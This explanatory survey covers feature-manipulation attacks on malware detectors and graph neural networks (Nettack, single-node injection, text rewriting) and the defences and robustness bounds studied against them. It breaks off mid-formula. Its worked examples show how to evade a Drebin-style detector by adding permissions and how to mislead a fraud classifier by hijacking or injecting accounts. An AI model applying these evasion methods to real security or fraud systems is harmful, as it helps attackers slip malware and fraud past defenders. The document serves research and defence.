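# Feature manipulation attacks on graph-based and interpretable classifiers, and the defences against them

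## What is feature manipulation, and when is an attacker adaptive?

Feature manipulation means deliberately altering the data a machine-learning classifier uses, so that it gives a wrong answer about an object whose nature has not changed. For example, a malware author adds harmless-looking permissions to an app so that a scanner passes it as clean, or a fraudster links an account to a few respectable ones so that a credit model stops flagging it. Researchers study such attacks, and the defences against them, under the name adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the field back to 1988, with demonstrations on linear spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks about a decade later.

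### A detector that adds up permissions

Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014, is a popular test case. Without running an app, it scans the app's compiled code and its manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components). For each string on a long list, such as a permission or a call to a system function, it records 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if not. The resulting row of $d$ ones and zeros is the app's feature vector, $x \in \{0,1\}^d$. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used vectors with 1,461,078 entries. The feature space is the set of all possible vectors, and the problem space is the set of real apps.

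A classifier is a function that maps a feature vector to a class. Drebin's is about as simple as they come. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write it as

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Training sets both. If $f(x) \ge 0$ the verdict is malware, otherwise benign. A toy version with five features and invented weights, and with $b = -1.0$, is enough to show what an attacker can do with it.

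| Feature | Weight | Present in the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +1.2 | yes |
| Call that reads the device's ID | +0.6 | yes |
| Suspicious web address | +0.9 | no |
| Camera hardware | −0.5 | no |
| Bluetooth component | −0.4 | no |

The app scores $1.2 + 0.6 - 1.0 = 0.8$, so it is classified as malware with a margin of 0.8, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. (With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the wrong ones.) Suppose the attacker may only add features. Declaring the camera lowers the score to 0.3, which is still malware. Declaring Bluetooth as well lowers it to −0.1, and the app passes as benign. The budget is the largest number of changes the attacker may make, so the attacker needs a budget of at least two to evade detection with this app.

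That answer depends on the ban on deletions. An attacker who could drop the text-message permission would need only one change, since $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$. But malware that makes money by sending text messages needs permission to send them. Demontis and colleagues treat adding features as generally safe for the attacker and removing them as hard. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) applies the same restriction to Drebin, allowing the attacker to inject up to 30 features into a vector of around a million but not to delete any.

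### Measuring the size of a change

For yes/no features, the natural measure of change is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two vectors differ. Papers also write it as the $L_0$ norm of the difference (how many entries changed) or the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes). These are equal when every entry is 0 or 1, so a budget of $k$ in either notation allows at most $k$ flips.

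Continuous features, such as the amount of a transaction or the brightness of a pixel, leave more choice in how to measure a change. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single entry. Image research often uses $L_\infty$ with a small bound $\epsilon$, which lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that with $\epsilon < 1$ an attacker could not change any binary features. With $\epsilon = 1$ the attacker could change all of them, so no value of $\epsilon$ sets a useful limit. Robustness figures for image classifiers therefore cannot be translated directly into figures for malware detectors.

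### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack the trained model stays fixed and the attacker alters its input. Let $y$ be the true class of $x$, let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{x' \in \Omega(x),\ d(x,x') \le k} \ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big).$$

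Here $d$ is the distance, $k$ is the budget, and $\Omega(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that the attacker could really produce. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) average this worst-case loss over many inputs to get one figure for a model. They also give a complementary definition, the smallest change that produces an error, again averaged over inputs. For the toy app with additions only, the smallest such change is two.

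Maximisation is easy for a linear score because the features contribute independently. The attacker sorts the permitted changes by how much each lowers the score and takes the top $k$, which is the optimal choice. This method doesn't carry over to a neural network, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Trying every combination is infeasible because there are roughly $10^{55}$ ways to pick ten features out of 1.46 million. Random sampling is little better at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Attackers therefore approximate the maximum, usually by following gradients, and this causes most of the difficulty in evaluating defences.

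A poisoning attack happens earlier, on the training data $D$. The attacker replaces $D$ with an altered version $\tilde D$ from a permitted set $\Phi(D)$, the defender trains on it unawares, and the errors show up afterwards:

$$\max_{\tilde D \in \Phi(D)} \ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta;\, \tilde D\big).$$

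Poisoning is an optimisation inside an optimisation. The inner problem is the defender's ordinary training run, and the outer problem is the attacker's search for training data that make the run produce a bad classifier. In the toy detector, an attacker who added enough harmless apps with the text-message permission to the training set could lower that permission's weight from 1.2, and the malware would then pass unchanged. Poisoning is the more computationally demanding problem, since in principle every candidate $\tilde D$ requires retraining the classifier.

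### Graphs

Some objects are linked, such as accounts that pay one another or papers that cite one another. Two tables describe a graph with $N$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link, and a 0 otherwise. Each row of the feature matrix $X$ is one node's feature vector. Cora, a widely used test graph, has 2,708 scientific papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links and 1,433 word features per paper. The task is to predict which of seven topics each paper belongs to.

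A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. The standard simple version, and the usual undefended baseline in robustness experiments, is the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One step of it is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right).$$

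The matrix $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with a link added from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own information. $\tilde D$ (unrelated to the poisoned data above) is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of links, including the self-link. $W^{(l)}$ contains the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The layer computes each node's new row by taking a weighted sum of the node's own row and its neighbours' rows, multiplying the result by the trained weights, and applying $\sigma$.

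The weight between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's link count plus one. For an account with three links, $\tilde d_i = 4$, so its own features have weight 0.25. The features of a neighbour with no other links ($\tilde d_j = 2$) have weight 0.35, and those of a neighbour with 99 links have weight 0.05. A node's own features can therefore count for less than those of a single neighbour with few links, which an attacker may control.

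Kipf and Welling used two such steps, so the prediction for a node depends on every node up to two links away. An attacker can change that prediction by editing the features of a neighbour's neighbour, without touching the target. Zügner and Günnemann therefore set two budgets for feature changes, a global one, $Q$, for the whole relevant neighbourhood and a local one, $q$, for each node in it. Attackers may also edit the links. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts both kinds of change under one budget, which limits the total number of changed entries in $A$ and $X$. Most research on graph defences has concentrated on the links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examined seven defences, only one of which came with any discussion of changed features.

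Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate on graphs than they are for apps, because the nodes to classify are often in the graph during training, without labels. On Cora, for example, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labels per class but with the features of every paper. An attacker who edits the unlabelled nodes before training therefore edits the training data too.

Mixing neighbours helps if they resemble each other. In a graph with this property, called homophily, linked nodes tend to share a class, as when papers mostly cite others on the same topic. Kipf and Welling note that links need not encode similarity, and in some graphs they do not. Several defences still assume homophily and treat a link between two very dissimilar nodes as probably forged.

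### Interpretable models and explanations

"Interpretability" means two different things in this literature, and each defence relies on one or the other. An interpretable model has a decision rule that a person can read directly, such as a linear score or a small decision tree. The toy detector is an example, since the five weights in the table above and a constant define it completely. The real Drebin is interpretable too, and it reports which features drove each verdict. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that these relevance values are exactly the model's weights, so the explanation accurately describes how the model decides.

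An explanation, by contrast, is something an analyst computes afterwards for a model too complicated to read. A common method takes the gradient of the model's output at the input in question, $x_0$, and treats the model as linear nearby. In the notation of Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*,

$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + w_c^\top (x - x_0), \qquad w_c = \nabla_x f_c(x_0),$$

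where $f_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$. Large entries of $w_c$ mark the features that matter most around $x_0$. This is an approximation, and it may be a poor one for yes/no features, where the smallest possible change is a jump from 0 to 1.

An attacker can also use the vector $w_c$. Liu and colleagues show that a step against $w_c$ is locally the most effective way to lower the model's confidence in class $c$, and that a standard gradient attack follows essentially this direction. Anyone who can compute the explanation therefore has a starting point for an attack. This doesn't settle whether interpretability helps attackers or defenders more, because defenders can use it too. They can read a linear model's weights to see whether it relies too heavily on a few features, or monitor a neural network's explanations for signs of tampering. These are separate strategies, so each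 needs its own evidence.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers are usually labelled by how much they know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of it, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge, who may still be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere in between.

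Definitions of grey-box, the middle of that range, differ between papers. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows how the detector extracts features and may query it without limit, receiving a confidence score each time. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who has, for example, the training labels and can train a substitute model on them. Under their definition, an attacker who has the graph's links and features and queries the model for scores is still black-box. Two papers that use the same label may therefore have tested quite different attackers, so it is safer to compare attackers by their knowledge and access than by label.

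*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and bound only by the stated limits on the attacker. A non-adaptive attack ignores the defence. Typically, the researcher builds it against an undefended model and then reuses it on the defended one.

One kind of defence deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features before the GCN runs. Earlier attacks tended to insert such links, so when a researcher tests the defence with one of those attacks, the filter removes many of the forged links and the defence looks strong. But an attacker who knows about the filter searches only among links that would pass it. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this as the obvious pitfall of defences that rely on a telltale property of forged links.

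Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box, which is reasonable as a definition of the worst case, but white-box access does not by itself make an attack adaptive. A researcher may have every parameter of a defended model and still run an off-the-shelf attack with default settings, which is hardly adaptive. An attack can also be adaptive without white-box access. Some defences distort the gradients that attacks rely on, and Carlini and colleagues note that an adversary who knows this can recover usable gradients through queries alone.

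Mujkanovic and colleagues call tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and they invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They grant in a footnote that non-adaptive attacks have some practical relevance, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. Both points seem right. We can learn something from a non-adaptive test about today's uninformed attackers, but almost nothing about what happens once the defence becomes known.

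### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may make any change within a stated budget. It is hard to measure because an attack tries only some of those changes. If it finds one that fools the model, that input is not robust, but if it finds none, a better attack might. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

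A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a given prediction. Zügner and Günnemann obtain theirs by bounding a node's worst-case margin over a set of possibilities that is larger than the attacker's real one but mathematically easier to handle. If the margin stays positive over this larger set, the prediction is safe. Some robust nodes fail the test because the set includes possibilities that no real attack could produce. The share of correct predictions with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust.

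Suppose a model still gets 60% of its predictions right under an attack, and a proof shows that 35% will stay correct under any allowed attack. Its robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%. The attack leaves 40% of inputs misclassified, including those the model already got wrong, and the status of the remaining 25% is unknown. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow this range. A second model that keeps 70% under some attack but has no certificate can't be ranked above the first on these figures, because its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

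For the linear toy detector, the two bounds meet. The best single addition lowers the score by 0.5, which is less than the margin of 0.8, so the detector is provably robust to a budget of one. The two-feature evasion shows that it is not robust to a budget of two. For neural networks, some gap between the bounds usually remains. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) addresses this gap by proving robustness for some nodes of a GCN and finding counterexamples for others.

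An upper bound on robustness from a weak attack can be far too high. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports a difference of over 22% between the robust accuracies that two attacks gave for the same image classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) introduces an attack on Android malware detectors that is built for yes/no features, and tests it against defences that include a detector for tampered inputs. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, and every time when up to 20 changes were allowed. It consistently outperformed the older attacks in the comparison, so robustness estimates based on those attacks had been too high.

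Certificates don't have this weakness, but they have other limits. Carlini and colleagues observe that a proof usually covers only a specific set of examples. It also holds only for the stated budget, so a certificate for ten changed features doesn't cover an attacker who can change eleven.

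## What can an attacker change in a graph?

An attacker who wants a graph neural network to misclassify one node, the target, can edit the target's own features, edit a neighbour's features, add or remove links, or add new nodes. These changes require very different kinds of access, and a successful attack reported in a paper may use any of them.

### Averaging over neighbours

A simple classifier shows how all four work. Each account has a single score, and the classifier averages the target's score with those of its neighbours. It flags the target as fraudulent if the mean is positive and passes it as legitimate if the mean is negative. A fraudulent account that scores 0.6 and has two neighbours, at 0.2 and 0.1, gets a mean of $0.9/3 = 0.3$, so the classifier flags it. The fraudster then takes over the first neighbour and edits its profile until it scores −1.0. The mean becomes $(0.6 -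 1.0 + 0.1)/3 = -0.1$ and the fraudulent account passes, although nothing about the account itself has changed.

The same edit fails against a better-connected account. If the account has eleven neighbours and the same starting mean of 0.3, lowering one of the twelve scores by 1.2 lowers the mean by only 0.1, to 0.2. In general, changing one of $n$ averaged scores by $\delta$ changes the mean by $\delta/n$.

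| Change | Mean with two neighbours | Mean with eleven neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Target's own score, from 0.6 to −1.0 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| One neighbour's score, from 0.2 to −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| New link to a node that scores −1.0 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

The last row also covers injected nodes, since the average doesn't depend on whether the neighbour is old or new. If no score can go below −1.0, the attacker needs four such links to flip the account with eleven neighbours. Real GNNs behave similarly. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of link changes needed to make a model misclassify a single node is usually proportional to the node's degree (its number of links).

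A GCN takes a weighted sum rather than a plain mean, and it gives more weight to neighbours with few links. A new account with a single link can therefore count for more than the account being classified.

### Who could make each change

Editing the target's own features is usually the easiest option, because the attacker often owns the target. A seller can rewrite a product description, and a spammer can rewrite a profile. But the edited object must still serve the attacker's purpose, so the spammer's profile must still advertise something.

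To edit a neighbour's features, an attacker must control somebody else's node. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, describe a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges an account the fraudster does not control. The fraudster needs at least one stolen password or willing accomplice per neighbour. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, criticise an earlier attack that edited the features of one existing node as unrealistic, because attackers rarely have the authority to make such edits.

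How easily an attacker can add a link depends on the platform. Following an account often needs nobody's consent, while a friendship needs the other side to accept. A researcher can add references to their own paper but can't make other people cite it. Formal attack models tend to give the attacker more freedom. In the model that Zügner and colleagues use, the attacker may change any link with a controlled node at either end, so a single controlled account can connect to every other node without needing consent.

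An attacker can easily add new nodes wherever registration is open. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, give fake accounts as their example and, like Tao and colleagues, present injection as the more practical threat because it leaves all existing records unchanged. The attacker also chooses every feature of the new node. But an injected node has no effect until it has a link, so the attacker still faces the difficulty of adding links.

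### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, can edit both features and links. It starts from a target $v_0$ and a set of attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only nodes other than the target. Each flipped feature or link counts as one unit towards a shared budget.

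To avoid retraining the GCN for every candidate change, the usual difficulty with poisoning, Nettack attacks a simpler stand-in, known as a surrogate model. Zügner and colleagues take a two-layer GCN and remove the non-linear function between the layers, so that the whole network collapses into one product:

$$Z' = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\hat A^2 X W\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

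The entry of $\hat A^2$ in row $v_0$ and column $u$ is the weight with which node $u$'s features reach the target in two steps. $W$ converts features into class scores, and the attacker trains it once, on the clean graph. The softmax only turns scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the attack drops it. Let $s_c$ be the target's score for class $c$, found in row $v_0$ and column $c$ of the remaining product. The attack tries to maximise

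$$\mathcal L_s = \Big(\max_{c \ne c_{\text{old}}} s_c\Big) - s_{c_{\text{old}}},$$

where $c_{\text{old}}$ is the target's original class. This is the margin with its sign reversed. Once it rises above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

Scoring a feature change is easy because the surrogate is linear in $X$. With the leading rival class $c$ held fixed, switching on feature $i$ at node $u$ adds

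$$[\hat A^2]_{v_0 u}\,\big(W_{ic} - W_{ic_{\text{old}}}\big)$$

to the loss, and switching it off subtracts the same amount. The first factor measures how strongly node $u$ influences the target, and the second measures how much better the feature fits the rival class than the original one. The best feature change combines an influential node with a telling feature.

Link changes are harder to score because they alter $\hat A$ itself, including the link counts in its denominators. A gradient would only approximate the change in loss, and Zügner and colleagues show cases where it has the wrong sign. They therefore compute the new loss exactly for each candidate link. This is practical because they derive a formula that updates each affected entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time, and because only nodes within two links of the target matter.

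The search is greedy. In each round, the attack compares the best permitted feature change with the best permitted link change, makes whichever raises the loss more, and repeats on the altered graph until the budget runs out. The researchers then train the real model on the resulting graph. Because they optimise the attack only against the surrogate, every success also shows that it transfers to the real model.

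### Keeping the changes unnoticeable

People cannot compare two graphs of thousands of nodes by eye, as they can two images, so Zügner and colleagues use two statistical tests instead.

Nettack checks link changes against the graph's degree distribution. In many real networks, this distribution roughly follows a power law, so a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Nettack fits one power law to the clean and altered graphs together and one to each separately, then compares the fits with a likelihood ratio. It accepts a link change only if the test statistic stays below about 0.004. This threshold is so strict that, according to the Nettack paper, two samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time.

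For features, the test is co-occurrence. The attack may always remove a feature, since removal can't create a strange combination. It may add a feature only if that feature has appeared often enough, elsewhere in the graph, alongside the features the node already has. In the Cora-ML data, the features are words in the abstracts of scientific papers. Without the test, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. When the test was applied, it chose words such as "bayesian" and "inference" for the neural network papers. The attack still succeeded under both constraints.

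Mujkanovic and colleagues doubt the value of the test on links because the degree distribution is only one arbitrary property of a graph and has no clear relation to the class of any particular node. They add that enforcing the test barely weakens an attack, so their decision to leave it out of their experiments seems reasonable. The co-occurrence test is closer to a real restriction, because a reader might well notice the word "chemical" in an abstract where it doesn't belong.

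### Nettack's results

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack on two citation networks, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. In each of five runs, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate classified correctly on the clean graph. They chose some nodes with a wide classification margin, some with a narrow one, and some at random. The budget for each target was its degree plus two. In the influencer attack, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the target. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN, retrained on the altered graph, still classified correctly.

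| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Random links from the target to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The direct attack defeats an undefended GCN almost completely. The influencer attack is much weaker, and on PolBlogs it hardly works. One plausible reason is that the average PolBlogs node has about 27 links, against fewer than six in Cora-ML, so five neighbours make up a small part of what the model averages. Random links attached directly to the target did at least as much damage as optimised changes to its neighbours, so access to the target seems to matter more than how well the changes are chosen.

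Nodes with many links were only slightly harder to attack directly. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with more than a hundred. This is consistent with the averaging example because the attacker's budget grew with the target's number of links. For a target with 100 links, the attacker could make 102 changes.

The attacker also doesn't need to see the whole graph. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker saw only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest to the target, whereas the influencer attack needed about 75%.

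When Nettack can change either links or features, it tends to change links. On Cora-ML, changing links raised the surrogate model's loss more than changing features did. Combining the two was most effective and needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification. Link changes alone also cut the accuracy of DeepWalk, which ignores features, from 0.82 to 0.02 on the same graph.

This preference probably comes partly from how the budget counts changes. A new link gives the target a share of another node's entire feature vector, plus some of what that node's neighbours contribute, yet it counts as one unit, the same as flipping one word out of a thousand or more. In practice, rewriting a whole profile may be easier than obtaining a single link, and a budget that reflected this could reverse the ranking. Nettack's results show that changing links has more effect per entry changed, but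 they don't show that it has more effect per unit of effort.

### One injected node with one link

Tao and colleagues limited the attacker to adding one new node with one link after the model was trained. They targeted every node in three graphs in turn. A GCN misclassified 100% of the targets in a sample of the social network Reddit, 98.60% in a sample of ogbn-products (a graph of products that customers bought together), and 94.98% in Citeseer.

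The attacker added only one node with one link, but it could set the node's entire feature vector. On Reddit and ogbn-products, where features are continuous, each value had to stay between the smallest and largest values already in the graph. On Citeseer, where features mark the presence of words, the new node could contain as many words as the existing paper with the most words. The attacker could link the node to either the target or one of the target's neighbours. An optimiser adjusted the features and the link together, using gradients through a surrogate GNN to reduce the target's margin.

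A tighter limit on features weakens the attack. When Tao and colleagues allowed only the average number of words on Citeseer instead of the maximum, the rate fell from 94.98% to 86.97%. The choice of features also matters. They adapted NIPA, an older injection attack, to give the new node a noisy version of a class average, and it raised the error of one GNN on ogbn-products only from 24.34% to 25.92%.

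The headline rates include nodes that the GCN misclassified even without an attack, which were 8.15%, 21.01% and 22.04% of clean test nodes on the three graphs. The graphs are also sparse, with an average of 3.7 to 7.4 links per node. Reddit and ogbn-products are random samples of much larger networks, and sampling cuts every link to a node outside the sample. As the averaging example shows, one injected neighbour has far more influence on a node with four links than on one with four hundred, so near-total success on these samples doesn't imply near-total success on the full networks.

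Optimising the injected node separately for each target is slow, so Tao and colleagues also trained a neural network, G-NIA, to produce it directly, which is roughly 500 times faster. They tested G-NIA against two kinds of GNN it had not seen in training, GAT and APPNP. On Reddit and ogbn-products it caused error rates of 94.60% or more. On Citeseer the error rates were only 36.49% and 28.91%, compared with 21.09% and 19.91% without an attack. Knowledge of the model matters much more when features are yes/no and the attacker can switch on only a few.

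### Injection from a single query

The injection attack that Kohli and Sikdar published in March 2026 uses a single query to the model, without surrogates or gradients. The query returns the model's output scores for all nodes as a matrix $Z$ with one row per node. The attacker then computes $u_1$, the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$, which describes the main pattern of variation in those scores across the graph. The attacker links each new node to every existing node with a positive entry in $u_1$, with a weight proportional to that entry.

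The injected nodes' features are zero by default, so they add no information of their own and do harm by connecting existing nodes. In a model with two averaging steps, information flows from existing nodes into an injected node and then to other existing nodes, which mixes scores from unrelated parts of the graph. Kohli and Sikdar prove that, for a linear two-layer GNN, weights of this form cause the largest possible change in the outputs for a given budget, if the attacker can compute the eigenvector from the model's internal scores. Using the visible outputs instead is an approximation.

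Here the attacker aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph rather than change the predicted class of one chosen node. The table below shows the linear model's loss in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Injected nodes, as a share of the graph | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.15 | 6.33 |
| 5% | 41.58 | 8.88 | 35.54 |
| 10% | 58.74 | 30.34 | 42.12 |

At 1%, the attack had little effect on two of the three graphs, and attacks that optimise their injections did better there. At 5% and above, it outperformed them on most graphs. But random weights did almost as much damage as the eigenvector, with a loss of 33.32 points on Cora at 5%, and did slightly more on Pubmed at 1%. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from what the threat model allows, and relatively little from the use of the eigenvector.

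Kohli and Sikdar's attack makes the unusual assumptions that the model accepts fractional link weights without checking them and that each new account can attach itself to a large part of the network. They say that filtering the input would remove much of the danger, and they list a better version for ordinary yes/no links as future work. The attack is better evidence of a careless implementation than of what fake accounts could do on a social network.

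Their comparison of architectures fits the averaging example. GIN, a GNN that sums the features of each node's neighbours, lost 50.25 points on Cora at 5%. When they switched it to taking the mean, it lost 4.70, probably because dividing by the total link weight leaves many weak links with little influence. This protection depends on the injected features being zero. GraphSAGE, another GNN that takes the mean, lost 3.11 points when the injected nodes had all-zero features, but 54.52 when they had random positive features.

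### When the feature is text

In the experiments described so far, the attacker sets entries of a feature vector directly. On a real platform, the attacker more often writes text, which an encoder turns into numbers. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, built a benchmark for this case from ten datasets, including citation networks, social networks and online shops. They compared ordinary GNNs, GNNs with built-in defences, and systems in which a large language model reads a node's text and sometimes its neighbours' text.

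The budget counts nodes with altered text, so rewriting a whole description uses no more of it than changing one word. A language model replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes for evasion and 80% of the training nodes for poisoning. Lei and colleagues also considered subtler attacks that swap individual words, but these transferred poorly from one model to another.

Plain GNNs such as the GCN held up well against the rewritten text. Several defended models did badly against the rewritten text even though they had done well against forged links, including GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. The language-model systems were weakest when the training text was corrupted. On Citeseer, one of them lost 25% accuracy, while most GNNs lost 5% to 10%.

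Lei and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness to text attacks and robustness to structure attacks. A model that relies on neighbours can average out a false description of the target but is vulnerable to forged neighbours. A model that relies on the target's own text has the opposite weakness. To get around this, they trained a language model, SFT-auto, to check first whether a node's text looks tampered with and, if it does, to classify the node from its neighbours alone. Its robustness to the two kinds of attack was more balanced than that of the other systems they compared.

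The good result for plain GNNs calls for some caution. Test nodes made up a fifth of each dataset in the evasion experiments, and training nodes a tenth in the poisoning experiments, so in both cases the attacker altered only about 8% of all nodes. Most nodes still had plenty of unaltered neighbours to average over. The main experiments also assumed an attacker who had the data but not the model, so the text wasn't tailored to defeat a GCN. The language-model systems used Mistral-7B, a model from 2023, so their results may not hold for current models.

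### A baseline for feature attacks

Researchers have studied links more than features for understandable reasons. Links distinguish graphs from other data, and feature attacks had already been studied in malware and images. Nettack then suggested that changing links was more effective than changing features, and defence designers responded to the attacks they had seen. Features are also hard to compare across datasets, because yes/no entries, continuous values and rewritten text each need a different kind of budget.

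Feature changes can still do damage. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (Goel, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) tested six GNNs on the related task of finding groups of closely connected nodes. Shifts in the distribution of node features were among the most damaging changes. However, these shifts came from adding noise to every node, which is a far larger change than a targeted attacker could usually make.

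Feature attacks also need their own baseline. For link attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues use a neural network that classifies each node from its features alone, so forged links can't affect it. If an attack lowers a GNN's accuracy below this network's, the defender would do better to ignore the links, and any claim that the GNN is robust at that attack budget is meaningless.

This comparison is useless for feature attacks, because the feature-only network is exposed to the same changes. The natural comparison is instead with label propagation, which uses links and known labels but no features. Each unlabelled node repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' class scores, while labelled nodes keep their known classes. Once the scores settle, each unlabelled node gets the class with the highest score. If two of a node's three neighbours have the known label "fraud" and the third has the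 label "legitimate", the method classifies the node as fraud whatever its profile contains.

Suppose a GNN classifies 85% of nodes correctly on clean data, and label propagation, which doesn't use features, classifies 70% correctly. If a feature attack lowers the GNN's accuracy to 75%, using features still helps, but if the attack lowers it to 60%, the defender should ignore them. A defence that raises the GNN's accuracy from 60% to 68% would improve on the undefended GNN but still be less accurate than label propagation without any defence.

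Label propagation is a strong baseline only where linked nodes tend to share a class and enough of them have labels. Elsewhere its accuracy is low, and almost any GNN will beat it. It also doesn't protect against forged links in general. An injected node with one link and no label is harmless because it can only repeat its neighbour's score, but new links between existing nodes can change the predictions. A test that allows changes to both features and links therefore needs both baselines, though an attacker with enough budget can damage either.

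## What can an attacker change in a feature vector and the object behind it?

Most published attacks on classifiers alter a feature vector, but a malware author has to distribute a working app. If no working app has the altered vector, the attack cannot be carried out. One rule intended to exclude such attacks on Drebin allows the attacker to add features but not delete them, so that $x'_i \ge x_i$ for every feature $i$.

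This add-only rule is an approximation. A feature records whether the scanner found a string, which can differ from what the app does. An attacker can rewrite the code so that the scanner misses the string, which changes a 1 to a 0 while preserving the app's function. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) tested several attacks of this kind. The rule can also overstate what an attacker can do, because a defender can sometimes remove additions that do nothing.

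### From the vector back to the app

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize the gap between feature vectors and real objects in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A feature mapping $\varphi: \mathcal Z \to \mathcal X$ turns each real object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker who has found a vector that fools the classifier needs to invert this mapping, which is generally impossible for software. Different apps can share a vector, some vectors correspond to no app, and $\varphi$ has no gradient to follow. Images are easier because an attacker can set each pixel directly.

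The framework puts four constraints on $T$, the sequence of edits that turns the object $z$ into $T(z)$.

| Constraint | Requirement | Example for an Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the edits automatically | The attacker can add code but not delete it |
| Preserved semantics | The object passes a set of tests of what it does | The malicious function gives the same output as before |
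| Plausibility | A person who inspects the object believes it is genuine | The code doesn't look artificially altered |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edits survive any cleaning before classification | The edits remain after a tool removes dead code |

Preserved meaning depends on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Plausibility often needs a human judge.

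Adding an unused permission easily meets the first two constraints. It may fail the fourth, since a defender can check which permissions the code uses and ignore the rest. Pierazzi and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier attack that only added entries to the manifest. The easiest additions to make are therefore also easy to filter out, and to prevent this an attacker may have to add code that uses them.

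But code brings other features with it. An inserted function may need parameters, libraries or class declarations, any of which can switch on entries that the attacker didn't want. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta,$$

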